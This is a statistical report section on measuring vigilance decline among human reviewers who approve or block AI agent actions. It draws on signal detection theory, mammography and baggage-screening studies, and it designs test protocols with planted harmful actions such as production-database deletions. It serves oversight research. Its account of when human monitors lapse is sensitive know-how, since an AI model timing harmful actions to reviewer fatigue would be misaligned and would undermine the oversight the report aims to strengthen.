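Psychologists have studied this kind of decline since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand that occasionally made a double jump. Detection fell steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). This fall is called the vigilance decrement, and researchers still disagree about whether it comes from lost sensitivity, a stricter criterion or lapses.

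The disagreement started as soon as researchers applied signal detection theory to the problem. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces it to two papers from 1963. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers became stricter, while Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor, using a clock hand that paused briefly, found that d' fell. By 1977 John Swets had reviewed several dozen studies and judged that observers consistently adopted a stricter criterion. A significant fall in d' was less common and was about 20% when it occurred.

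Raja Parasuraman then proposed that sensitivity falls only under particular conditions. In one of his experiments, people heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone within a burst of noise, and others listened for a tone slightly louder than the usual one, which they had to keep in mind. Hits and false alarms fell in all the groups, but d' fell only for people comparing loudness at the faster rate. Judi See and colleagues disputed such a narrow rule in a 1995 meta-analysis. Across 138 experimental conditions, sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71 on a standardized scale, and it fell in many kinds of task.

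#### When false alarms are already near zero

In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that many of these losses were artefacts. A stricter criterion should lower both hits and false alarms. If observers already make almost no false alarms, the false-alarm rate can barely fall, so the drop in hits looks like lost sensitivity. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe the same floor effect and recommend tasks that produce more false alarms.

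The same problem arises when a reviewer rarely blocks harmless actions. Suppose H is 0.60 and F is 0.005 at the start of a session, which gives a d' of 2.83. The reviewer then becomes less ready to block, so H falls to 0.40 and F to 0.001, but sensitivity stays the same. If each period contains 100 harmless actions, the most likely result is no false blocks in either. The log-linear correction replaces both zero rates with about 0.005, so the computed d' falls from 2.83 to about 2.33 and the analyst would wrongly report a loss of sensitivity.

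Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included lures, which named animals without four legs. Both sensitivity and criterion appeared to change over time when the analysis covered every word. When it covered only the targets and the lures, which people confused more often, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity held steady. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, replied that the experiment was unsuitable for measuring either. Klein and Feltmate agree that the 2016 paper ignored much of the earlier evidence.

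Reviewers at a gate could be measured with lures, which here would be harmless actions that look dangerous. These will draw more false blocks than routine actions, which raises F from near zero. The harmless twins described earlier work well as lures.

#### Curves that separate the explanations

Other researchers have varied the signal's strength and plotted the share of "yes" answers against it, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses in attention lower its maximum, because an inattentive person misses even the strongest signals.

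The first results supported all three explanations. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) compared the first and last blocks of a visual task for 99 people and found a stricter criterion, more lapses and lower sensitivity. The evidence for lower sensitivity has since weakened. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, 2021) repeated the experiment online and found decisive evidence of more lapses but only anecdotal evidence of lost sensitivity. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, attributed most of the decline to criterion and lapses. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2023) reached a similar conclusion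 using data from 553 people.

In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) tried hardest to provoke a loss of sensitivity. Their 356 participants judged the distance between two small marks in moving visual noise, 40 times a minute. The analysis gave decisive evidence that the criterion became stricter and lapses more frequent, and decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The team also reanalysed an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified model. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) also favour a change in criterion as the explanation, in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*.

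Some recent evidence still suggests that sensitivity itself falls during a session. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, had 595 students watch for a zero among similar characters, each visible for 40 milliseconds. The task lasted nine minutes and was split into five blocks. d' fell by 0.17 per block in the group without feedback and by 0.03 in the group that saw an accuracy score after every block. Part of the fall may come from a floor on false-alarm rates. The researchers replaced rates of zero with 0.01, so a person with no false alarms couldn't register as any stricter. But across both groups the false-alarm rate, if anything, rose slightly, which a stricter criterion alone wouldn't cause. The benefit of feedback suggests that the students could still do the task but had been giving it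 less attention.

Most of these tasks are very different from an approval gate, where the prompt stays on the screen until the reviewer answers. Gyles and colleagues' number task is somewhat closer because it depends on judgement rather than eyesight. People saw four three-digit readings at a time and decided which of two sources had produced them. Between the first and last four minutes, lapses increased, but people's estimates of each set's average became more precise. These changes partly cancelled out, and the responses changed little.

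A stricter criterion and more lapses are therefore the likelier causes of a decline in reviewers' performance, though nobody has tested this on reviewers of agent actions. Lapses may also be harder to tell apart from lost sensitivity in this work than in the laboratory. A reviewer who reads `rm -rf` but no longer opens the folder has examined the prompt, but has less evidence to judge it by. This lowers the reviewer's sensitivity, even if opening the folder would restore it at once.

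### Telling the explanations apart at a gate

Testers can apply the S-shaped curve to reviewers by planting harmful actions that range from subtle to blatant. A subtle action might widen a file permission that exposes customer records, and a blatant one might delete a production database with no backup. The next table covers a hypothetical reviewer whose hit rate for moderately obvious harm falls from 60% to 30%, and shows the share of each kind of action the reviewer blocks under each explanation. The row for lost sensitivity assumes that the cut-off stays fixed and that sensitivity falls by the same proportion for every kind of harm.

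| | Harmless | Subtle harm | Moderate harm | Blatant harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 6% | 29% | 60% | 99% |
| Later, if sensitivity falls | 6% | 16% | 30% | 77% |
| Later, if the criterion is stricter | 1% | 9% | 30% | 95% |
| Later, if half the prompts go unread | 3% | 14% | 30% | 50% |

The explanations predict very different miss rates for blatantly harmful actions, but not for moderately harmful ones. A dozen blatantly harmful actions late in the session would be enough to tell whether a reviewer has adopted a stricter criterion or is leaving half the prompts unread. If testers treat three or more misses as a sign of lapses, they will be wrong only about 2% of the time, whichever of the two explanations is true. To distinguish lost sensitivity from these two, they need more items or a good estimate of F.

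Smaller lapse rates are harder to measure. *Psychophysics with children* used 16 easy items per child to detect inattention, and most children made no errors on them. A reviewer who approves 17% of prompts unread would still block all 16 blatant actions in about one test in twenty. Pooling items across sessions gives a more precise estimate, but testers need a varied supply because reviewers will come to recognize repeated items, such as a command to delete a production database.

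Confidence ratings can also help, at least in principle, to distinguish unread approvals from a stricter criterion for blocking. If reviewers approve actions unread and mark those approvals "certain", the cumulative hit rate has a ceiling, as explained earlier, which would be about 29% in the Anthropic example. Under a stricter criterion, the rate would rise above 29%, because the reviewer would have had doubts about some of the harmful actions they approved.

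This only works if the ratings carry information, and they may carry little for work done by agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't.

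Few of those failures were due to carelessness. In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participant checked more than the study required, but often the checks were too general to expose the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example. Five times a participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it. People with several minutes for each task may fail differently from people answering their sixtieth prompt, so a test at the gate should record what reviewers opened as well as what they decided.

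Decision times can reveal some cases where reviewers approved an action without reading it, but they are weaker evidence of how carefully reviewers read. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but fixing a defect itself takes time.

### Placing test actions through the session

To measure change within a session, every reviewer needs both harmful and harmless test actions early and late in the session. If different people were tested at each point, a hastier late group could be mistaken for a decline. Real flagged actions are a poor substitute for test actions because the work changes during a session. An agent may read files in the first hour and deploy software in the second, so the later actions could be harder to judge even for a fresh reviewer.

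Suppose 30 reviewers each work four sessions of 100 prompts. The testers define the first 25 prompts of each session as the early period and the last 25 as the late period. In each period they plant one harmful action and four harmless ones at random positions. One of the harmless actions is the twin of a harmful action from another session. Across the group, this gives 120 decisions on harmful actions and 480 on harmless ones per period, which is enough to distinguish a false-block rate of 3% from 0.5%. If H is near 0.60, F is near 0.06 and the decisions are treated as independent, the study would have 80% power to detect a change of about 0.6 in d' or 0.3 in c. It could measure change in the group but not in any one reviewer, because each reviewer would judge only four planted harmful actions per period.

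Researchers should also randomize the order of actions for each reviewer, so that each action appears early for some reviewers and late for others. In the Python study, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another. If the easier items came early, the difference in difficulty would look like fatigue.

The early period has to begin with the first prompt. The performance of Mackworth's observers fell most in the first half hour, and that of Robison and colleagues' students fell within minutes, so a test that uses the first hour as its baseline could miss most of the change. A few test actions in the middle of the session would show whether the decline levels off. Testers should record both the number of prompts and the time elapsed, because 50 prompts in 20 minutes may affect a reviewer differently from 50 spread over an afternoon.

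Adding more harmful actions would improve precision but could remove the effect under study. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, people who monitored for rare targets missed 40% of them in the first block and up to 76% by the last. With frequent targets, misses fell from 29% to about 17%. The rare condition had only two targets per block, so its figures are rough, but the trends in the two conditions went in opposite directions. Adding reviewers or sessions is a safer way to get more data.

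Reviewers should also get no feedback until the session ends. A message such as "you missed a test" would reveal that tests are running, and Robison and colleagues' results suggest that even a summary score can prevent much of the decline. Klein and Feltmate note that a telephone call or a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's experiments, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. The log should therefore record breaks, and a reviewer who returns from one starts a new session.

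#### Analysing by time on task

Computing H and F separately for the early and late periods is a sensible first look. A probit regression uses all the decisions at once and gives the changes in d' and c directly. Let t be the time on task, from 0 at the start of the session to 1 at the end, and let x be +½ for a harmful action and −½ for a harmless one. The model for the probability p of a block is:

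z(p) = −(c₀ + c₁t) + (d₀ + d₁t)x

For harmful actions, z(p) is z(H), and for harmless ones it is z(F). The difference z(H) − z(F) is d₀ + d₁t, which is d' at time t, and −[z(H) + z(F)]/2 is c₀ + c₁t, which is the criterion at time t. So d₁ is the rate at which sensitivity changes over the session, and c₁ is the rate at which the criterion changes. The glmer function in R's lme4 package can fit the model, with terms that let reviewers differ in their starting values and rates of change, and let actions differ in difficulty. If the decline is steep at first, the logarithm of the prompt number may fit better than a straight line.

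The regression has the same weaknesses as d' and c. If the curves have unequal widths, a stricter criterion will change d₁ even when sensitivity is constant. If reviewers start approving prompts unread, both d₁ and c₁ will change. In the running example, halving the share of prompts examined gives −0.45 for d₁ and +0.55 for c₁. A fuller model multiplies p by the share examined and lets that share change with t. Ordinary regression software can't fit this model, but maximum likelihood or Bayesian software can if the test includes enough blatant actions to estimate the lapse rate.

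### After a visible failure

Attention can also rise during a session, for example when the agent makes an obvious mistake. Dissanayake and colleagues' study included tasks in which the agent's code failed the automatic checks and a comment explained why. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task containing the defect came immediately after one of these visible failures, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A single success may have restored their trust in the agent.

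Dissanayake and colleagues call the effect suggestive, and the evidence for it is thin. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and one more repair would have doubled their success rate. The difference was barely significant in a test that allowed for repeated tasks by the same person (p = 0.046), although it remained after adjusting for the difficulty of each task (p = 0.020). Overall, participants fixed about as many silent defects before meeting a visible failure (38.9%) as afterwards (40%), so the effect appears only when the later tasks are split by their distance from the failure.

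The study also lacks a false-block rate, so it doesn't show whether participants became better at recognizing defects or just more suspicious. Suspicion alone wouldn't have been enough in the study, because participants had to find and correct each defect. At an approval gate, however, a suspicious reviewer can raise their hit rate by blocking more, and may hold up many harmless actions after every error message.

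Testers could settle this by staging a harmless but visible failure at a random point and planting harmful and harmless actions one, two, five and ten prompts later. If H rises and F doesn't, reviewers have become more sensitive for a while. If both rise and d' stays the same, only their criterion has changed. Real failures are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because agents probably fail more often on difficult work, where the next prompt is also harder to judge.

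Studies should record how many prompts have passed since the last failure, even if failures aren't their subject. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* shows that if earlier trials bias a person's decisions, pooling those decisions produces a curve that seems to include lapses. A reviewer who is reluctant to block after a long run without failures, but quick to block after a failure, could therefore appear to have skipped prompts they had read.

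## Comparing shifts, weeks and reviewers

An organization may also want to know whether the night shift catches fewer harmful actions than the day shift, whether this month was worse than last month, or whether one reviewer needs help. Adding up the outcomes for each team or month and computing d' and c from the totals gives the wrong d' if the reviewers have different criteria, even if they are all equally sensitive.

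Suppose day and night reviewers all have a d' of 2. Day reviewers have a criterion of 0 and night reviewers have a criterion of 1, so the night shift is more reluctant to block. Each shift judges the same number of harmful actions and the same number of harmless ones.

| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Night | 0.50 | 0.023 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Both shifts merged | 0.67 | 0.091 | 1.78 | 0.45 |

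The two shifts' results are points on the same ROC curve. That curve bows upwards, so the average of two points on it lies below it, on the curve of a less sensitive reviewer. A company that had only day reviewers last quarter and then added a night shift would see its overall d' fall from 2 to 1.78, even though no reviewer had become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

Merging can also make d' too high. Suppose the day shift, which blocks readily, handled 80 of the 100 harmful actions but only 200 of the 1,000 harmless ones. H would then come mostly from the day shift and F mostly from the other shift, which blocks less readily, so the merged d' would be about 2.4.

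The same error arises within one person's record when their criterion wanders. If it varies between decisions along a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the d' computed from the totals is:

d' from totals = d' / √(1 + τ²)

With a true d' of 2 and a τ of 0.5, the computed d' is 1.79, close to the figure for the merged shifts, whose criteria also have a standard deviation of 0.5. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* (Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same bias in simulated observers, whose computed d' was lower when the criterion fluctuated, even though their true sensitivity never changed. A reviewer who becomes less consistent about how much danger to tolerate can therefore seem to have become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

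### A regression that keeps the groups apart

The remedy is to estimate the criterion and the sensitivity of each group within one model. The probit regression used above for time on task can do this. With x again +½ for a harmful action and −½ for a harmless one, its basic form is:

P(block) = Φ(d'x − c)

Φ is the reverse of the z-transform and turns a position on the normal scale back into a probability. To compare shifts, let n be 0 for a day decision and 1 for a night decision:

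P(block) = Φ[(d₀ + d₁n)x − (c₀ + c₁n)]

Software reports four coefficients for this model. The intercept is −c₀, the coefficient of x is d₀, the coefficient of n is −c₁, and the coefficient of the product of n and x (their interaction) is d₁. For the two shifts above, these are 0, 2, −1 and 0. The interaction is 0, so the shifts are equally sensitive. The coefficient of n is −1, so c₁ is 1 and the night shift's criterion is one unit higher.

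The same interpretation applies to any comparison of groups. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* compares how well students with and without dyslexia recognize spelling errors. A main effect of group indicates that the groups use different criteria, and an interaction between group and type of word indicates that they differ in their ability to tell right from wrong spellings. Because the students also graded their certainty, the study used an ordinal version of the regression, which estimates one criterion for each boundary between grades. Analyzing graded decisions from reviewers would require the same version.

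Coding harmless actions as 0 and harmful ones as 1 changes what the intercept means. *The effects of communicating illness diagnostic and treatment information*, a study of when people expect antibiotics, uses this coding and defines the criterion as the distance of the cut-off from the centre of the "noise" curve, which is k in this report's notation, not c. Suppose day reviewers have a d' of 2, night reviewers have a d' of 1, and both have a c of 0. Then k is 1 by day and 0.5 by night, and an analyst who mistook the intercept for c would wrongly report a difference in c.

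#### Terms for reviewers and actions

To allow for repeated decisions by the same reviewer and about the same action, a multilevel model adds a separate criterion and sensitivity for each reviewer, and a term for how alarming each action looks apart from whether it is harmful. In the notation of R's lme4 package, the model is:

block ~ x * night + (x | reviewer) + (1 | action)

*Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* uses a formula of this kind for perception experiments, and drops the individual terms for sensitivity if the software warns that the data can't support them. Dropping them treats all reviewers as equally sensitive, so the difference between shifts will look more certain than it is.

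*Behavioral effects of rhythm, carrier frequency and temporal cueing* estimates everything in one model instead of feeding separate values of d' into a second analysis. Reviewers rarely judge equal numbers of actions, so a single model has an advantage over computing d' for each reviewer and then comparing the averages. It gives less weight to a d' based on five harmful actions than to one based on fifty.

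The action terms also change the unit of d'. Ordinary d' includes differences between actions in the noise, whereas the multilevel model removes them and so gives a larger d'. If the action terms have a standard deviation of 0.75, a d' of 2.25 from the model corresponds to 2.25/√(1 + 0.75²), or 1.8, calculated from the counts. An analyst who changes method halfway through the year needs to convert one set of d' values to the unit of the other.

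### Estimates for individual reviewers

Most reviewers will have judged only a few harmful actions of known status, so their separate estimates will be erratic. A multilevel model draws each estimate towards the group average, and draws it further when the reviewer has less data. In the simplest case, the weight on the reviewer's own result is:

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true d' across reviewers, and SE is the standard error of this reviewer's d'. The rest of the weight, 1 − w, goes to the group average.

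Suppose true d' averages 1.8 across reviewers with a standard deviation of 0.4, and one reviewer's counts give a d' of 0.8. The table shows the model's estimate of that reviewer's true d' after different amounts of testing.

| Harmful and harmless actions judged | Standard error | Weight on own result | Model's estimate | Chance that true d' is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 50 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 1.51 | 6% |
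| 20 and 200 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 1.18 | 23% |
| 80 and 800 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 67% |

The model's benefit is clearest when a manager looks for the weakest of many reviewers. If 30 people each judge only 5 harmful and 50 harmless actions, the lowest computed d' will typically be about 0.3, while the lowest true d' will be nearer 1. The reviewer with the lowest computed d' has probably been unlucky as well as weak. The model's estimates account for that luck and are closer to the truth on average.

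However, it can also hide a poor reviewer. After a short test, someone whose true d' is 0.8 will get an estimate of about 1.5, which is only slightly below average. Weak reviewers appear safer the less they have been tested. Reporting the chance that d' is below some minimum, as in the last column, shows when there is too little evidence. A chance of 6% after five harmful actions is a reason to test more, since the chance before any testing was about 2%.

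The model also assumes that reviewers' true values follow a bell curve. A reviewer who approves everything unread doesn't fit that curve, and the model will treat their record as unusually bad luck. Newcomers may not fit it either. If experienced reviewers are better, the model should include experience as a predictor, so that it pulls newcomers' estimates towards those of other newcomers.

### Gradual drift and sudden switching

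Comparing one month with the next assumes that a reviewer's criterion and sensitivity stay constant within each month. Two families of models drop this assumption. In one, the criterion or sensitivity changes a little with each decision, and in the other, the reviewer switches between distinct states.

#### Models of drift

The simplest drift model is a random walk, in which the criterion at each decision equals the previous one plus a small random step. Steps with a standard deviation of 0.02 would typically carry it a whole unit in 2,500 decisions. A random walk has no home value, so a more flexible version multiplies the criterion's distance from its long-run average by a number a at each step:

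cₜ = c̄ + uₜ, where uₜ = a uₜ₋₁ + random step

If *a* is 1, this is a random walk. If *a* is just below 1, the criterion drifts but tends to return toward its average. *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion* (2022) simulated observers with *a* equal to 0.9995. At that value, half of any displacement fades after about 1,400 decisions, or about 14 sessions for a reviewer who sees 100 prompts a session.

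Earlier methods fixed a in advance and needed a lot of data. Vloeberghs and colleagues report that the developers of one method tested it on 40,000 simulated decisions and 50,000 by rats. Their own multilevel model estimates a from the data. By combining data from different participants, it recovers each person's wandering criterion from about 500 decisions. At a gate, these must be decisions on actions already known to be harmful or harmless, because a run of blocks might otherwise mean that the queue had become more dangerous. A reviewer who meets ten planted actions a session would need 50 sessions to reach 500.

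Sensitivity can follow a random walk in the same way, but letting both quantities vary requires more data, because the reviewer must then judge enough harmless actions each week to show changes in F as well as H.

Drift can also be mistaken for other effects. Vloeberghs and colleagues simulated observers who ignored their previous answer, but they still seemed inclined to repeat it because their criterion drifted. Similarly, a reviewer who blocks several prompts in a row after an agent's visible failure may be in a cautious period that began before the failure.

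#### Models of switching

In a hidden Markov model, a reviewer is in one of a few states at each decision and may change state before the next. Each state has its own rule for answering. *Latent Variable Sequence Identification for Cognitive Models with Neural Network Estimators* (2024) describes a common version in which each rule is a regression like the one above. Its three-state example has 21 parameters, nine for the chances of moving between states and twelve for the regressions.

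A model with two states would be enough to describe a reviewer who is either attentive, with some d' and c, or inattentive and approving nearly everything. Suppose an attentive reviewer has a 2% chance of becoming inattentive at each prompt, and an inattentive one has a 10% chance of recovering. Attentive runs then last 50 prompts on average and inattentive runs last 10, so the reviewer is inattentive for about a sixth of the session.

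Researchers have found such states in people, although in very different tasks. *HMM for Discovering Decision-Making Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning Experiments* (2024) modelled people learning which choices brought rewards, and assumed that they alternated between an engaged state and a lapsed state in which they chose at random. Participants with major depression spent more of their time in the lapsed state than healthy participants did. Engagement scores were also related to clinicians' ratings of participants' difficulty concentrating, which suggests that the states weren't an artefact of the model. Responses were faster in the lapsed state, so response times can help identify it. *Shared hidden-factor information framework for multiple behavioral tasks* (2026) also lets measured characteristics affect the chance of switching between states. At a gate, these might include the time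 since the last break or the length of the queue.

Both studies treat a lapse as random guessing, which poorly describes a reviewer who lapses into clicking "approve". *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* offers a closer parallel. It fitted a four-state model to the choices of mice reporting which side a stimulus appeared on. In two states the mice were engaged and had little bias, and in the other two they were disengaged and strongly favoured one answer.

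#### When the data can't separate them

A long run of approvals can come from a criterion that has drifted very high or from a spell of inattention. Blatantly harmful test actions can distinguish the two, as they do within a session, but their spacing matters. In the example above, the correlation between a reviewer's states at two prompts falls by 12% for each prompt of distance between them, to 0.28 at 10 prompts and below 0.002 at 50. If harmful test actions come 50 prompts apart, the reviewer's states at successive tests are almost uncorrelated, so the results can show how often the reviewer lapses but not whether lapses come in runs.

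Every prompt has a response time, so response times can reveal runs that the test actions miss. A sudden drop from ten seconds a prompt to one, followed by an equally sudden return, would favour switching over slow drift. But a two-state model will also fit a slow drift, by dividing it into a "before" and an "after".

A reviewer's behaviour may change both gradually and in sudden jumps. *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models* (2024) fitted models of changing decision parameters to individuals whose instructions alternated between speed and accuracy. Some of its models combine small steps with occasional jumps, and different versions fitted different people best. A sensible test is to fit both kinds of model to some of a reviewer's sessions and see which better predicts the rest. If neither does clearly better, the data show that the reviewer's behaviour is unstable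 but not how it changes. Most organizations will have too few labelled decisions for this test and should use the regression to compare weeks or months instead.

### Evidence from screening programmes

Breast screening offers the largest record of trained people making repetitive decisions about rare dangers. As at a gate, readers can take as long as they like over each case. Recalling a woman for further tests corresponds to blocking an action, and a recall of a woman without cancer corresponds to a false block. (Radiologists call the hit rate "sensitivity", a different quantity from d'.)

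#### Position in the session

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway's screening programme. They defined a batch as a run of readings without a 15-minute break, and adjusted for the time of day, the weekday and differences between radiologists. The hit rates and false-positive rates below come from their model. The values of d' and c were calculated from those rates and aren't in the paper.

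| Position in batch | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 60 | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.82 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

As the batch went on, the radiologists found fewer cancers and recalled fewer healthy women. Together, these changes amount almost entirely to a stricter criterion, although the drop in cancers found would look like fatigue on its own. Allowing for unequal variances wouldn't change this much, since with a slope of 0.6, d_a would fall only from 2.64 to 2.57 between positions 10 and 150.

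All the hit rates are probably too high, because the study counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had spotted it. It counted cancers that both radiologists missed, and that appeared between screenings, as healthy cases.

The order of cases can also distort the unadjusted figures. Radiologists caught 93.2% of cancers in the first three positions and 83.7% after position 66. Combined with the false-positive rates, this implies that d' fell from about 3.0 to 2.8. But the first three positions contained nearly twice as many detected cancers per thousand readings. The researchers suspect that colleagues sometimes told the radiologist about a suspicious case, which the radiologist then read first, and they left those positions out of the adjusted analysis. At a gate, a supervisor who passes urgent prompts to whoever is just starting a shift would create the same false decline.

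The English evidence has a better measure of misses. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed about 1.07 million women for three years after screening, so its misses include cancers that neither reader had seen. As the 360 readers worked through 200 cases without a 20-minute break, their recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and their average time per case from 74 to 55 seconds. Detection didn't change significantly. The researchers report a stricter criterion and no corresponding change in d'.

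The conclusion that detection did not decline is less secure than the size of the study suggests. The odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998 for every five additional cases, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, that range is equivalent to anything from a fall of about 21% in the odds of detection to a rise of about 3% (a calculation not in the paper). The result is therefore compatible with the small fall in Norway.

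Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also checked whether differences between the women or between the readers explained the fall in recall during a session. In half of the original trial, two readers had examined the same women in opposite orders, and recall fell for both, so the later women can't simply have been healthier. Recall also fell within sessions of every length, so the fall wasn't caused by quick readers with low recall rates working longer.

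Two further studies also suggest that reviewers flag less as a session goes on. AuntMinnie's *Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost* reports research led by Craig Abbey on a three-dimensional form of mammography, in which false positives and reading times fell during a batch while the hit rate stayed the same. If the hit rate held steady, d' rose as well as c. In *Temporal effects in a security inspection task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007), certified baggage screeners worked for four hours or 1,000 images. Hits and false alarms both fell between the first and fourth hours, which the researchers attributed to a shift in criterion with unchanged sensitivity.

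These readers had chosen when to stop, or were looking at images rather than commands. They also knew that a missed cancer could kill someone, whereas a reviewer may think that a later check will catch a bad deletion. The studies are good evidence that the hit rate can fall over a shift without a fall in sensitivity, but they don't show how fast either one will change at a gate.

#### Time of day

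Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2020), in *Time of day and mammographic reader performance*, used the same Norwegian readings to study time of day. As the day went on, the readers' hit rate fell and they recalled fewer healthy women, changes that again fit a stricter criterion. In an American study, the odds of recall instead rose with every hour, according to the Radiological Society of North America in *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs*. The study covered 97,671 mammograms read by 18 radiologists, according to The Hospitalist. It measured recalls and false positives but not misses, so the radiologists may have lost sensitivity later in the day or may just have become more cautious.

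#### The order of cases

Two readers might catch more cancers if one read the mammograms in reverse order, because they would then be at their worst on different women. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* gives this as the reasoning for the English trial, which covered more than a million women at 46 centres. The change affected neither cancer detection nor overall recall, though AuntMinnie's *What's the sweet spot for batch reading mammograms?* reports that individual readers' recall rates fell from 6.4% to 4.6% over 40 cases. Detection stayed nearly level during a session, so reversing the order could do little to improve it.

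Grouping similar cases may help more. In an experiment reported in AuntMinnie's *Mammogram reads improve when arranged from low to high breast density*, 13 radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, in three orders. In random order, they caught 81% of cancers and correctly cleared 86% of healthy women. When the examinations were arranged from low to high breast density, they still caught 81% of cancers but cleared 89% of healthy women, and took 24.3 seconds per examination instead of 27.9.

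Those percentages imply that d' rose from about 1.96 to 2.10 and c from 0.10 to 0.17. If every reading were independent, the rise in d' would be only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. A gate that showed all the deletions together might produce a similar gain, but that would need to be tested in a trial.

### Practice, fatigue and changes in staff

A team's average can change because its members are tired, because they have learned something, or because some of them have been replaced. Suppose ten reviewers each have a d' of 2.0. Four leave, and their replacements start at 1.2, so the team's average drops to 1.68. As the newcomers improve to 1.6 over three months, the average recovers to 1.84. A separate average for the six who stayed would show that their performance never changed.

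Fatigue builds up during a session and fades with rest, while practice accumulates over a reviewer's whole time in the job. The regression can therefore include the number of prompts since the last break, the total number the reviewer has handled, the calendar week and a term for each reviewer, each with its own interaction with x. Staggered starting dates make it possible to separate the effects of experience and calendar week. No model can do this if everyone joined on the same day and works at the same pace, because the two then rise together.

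After a break, a reviewer may not return to the rate they started the day with. In the English data, readers began the day with a recall rate of about 5%, which fell to 3.5% by the 200th case. When the analysis included sessions that followed breaks as short as 20 minutes, the starting rate was 4.7%. The log should record how long each break lasted, because a session after lunch has a different baseline from the first session of the day.

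Comparisons between experienced and inexperienced people don't separate the effects of practice from those of selection. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The 21 who read mammograms routinely caught 85% of cancers and wrongly recalled 34% of healthy women. The seven who didn't caught 84% and wrongly recalled 44%. These figures imply a d' of about 1.4 for the routine readers and 1.2 for the others, and the routine readers were somewhat less ready to recall. Practice may have taught the routine readers to recognize harmless features, or people who are good at reading mammograms may read more of them.

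It is also unclear whether learning or selection explains the results of the Norwegian study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume*, which covered 2.3 million examinations by 121 radiologists. *Research Shows Connection Between Radiology Reading Volume and False-Positive Rates in Mammography*, from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that reading 4,000 to 10,000 mammograms a year may be best for performance. Following each reviewer from their first week would separate learning from selection better than comparing people with different workloads.

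A control group helps separate changes in reviewers from changes in their work. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, randomly assigned airport screeners to sessions of up to 60 minutes or the usual 20, and followed 41 of them for four months. The share of bags rejected rose over the months in both groups, which the researchers attribute to seasonal changes in baggage. Without the control group, the rise could have been mistaken for an effect of longer sessions. The two groups detected almost the same share of projected threats, 85.5% and 85.7%, but the researchers had no false-alarm rate from the airport, so they couldn't separate sensitivity from criterion.

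### A monitoring routine

The comparisons become much simpler if every shift judges some of the same planted actions. Each action should go to day and night reviewers equally often, and no reviewer should see it twice. If the shifts have no planted actions in common, the regression can't separate a shift's poor performance from the difficulty of the actions it judged.

A common set of cases also shows which differences between people are real. The 28 radiologists' hit rates ranged from 63% to 97%, but each had read only about 30 cancers. If all of them had a true hit rate of 84%, chance alone could spread their scores from roughly 70% to 97%, so their differences in catching cancer could be mostly luck. Their rates of correctly clearing healthy women ranged from 34% to 85%, much wider than the range of about 57% to 71% expected from chance, so they clearly differed in how often they recalled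 healthy women.

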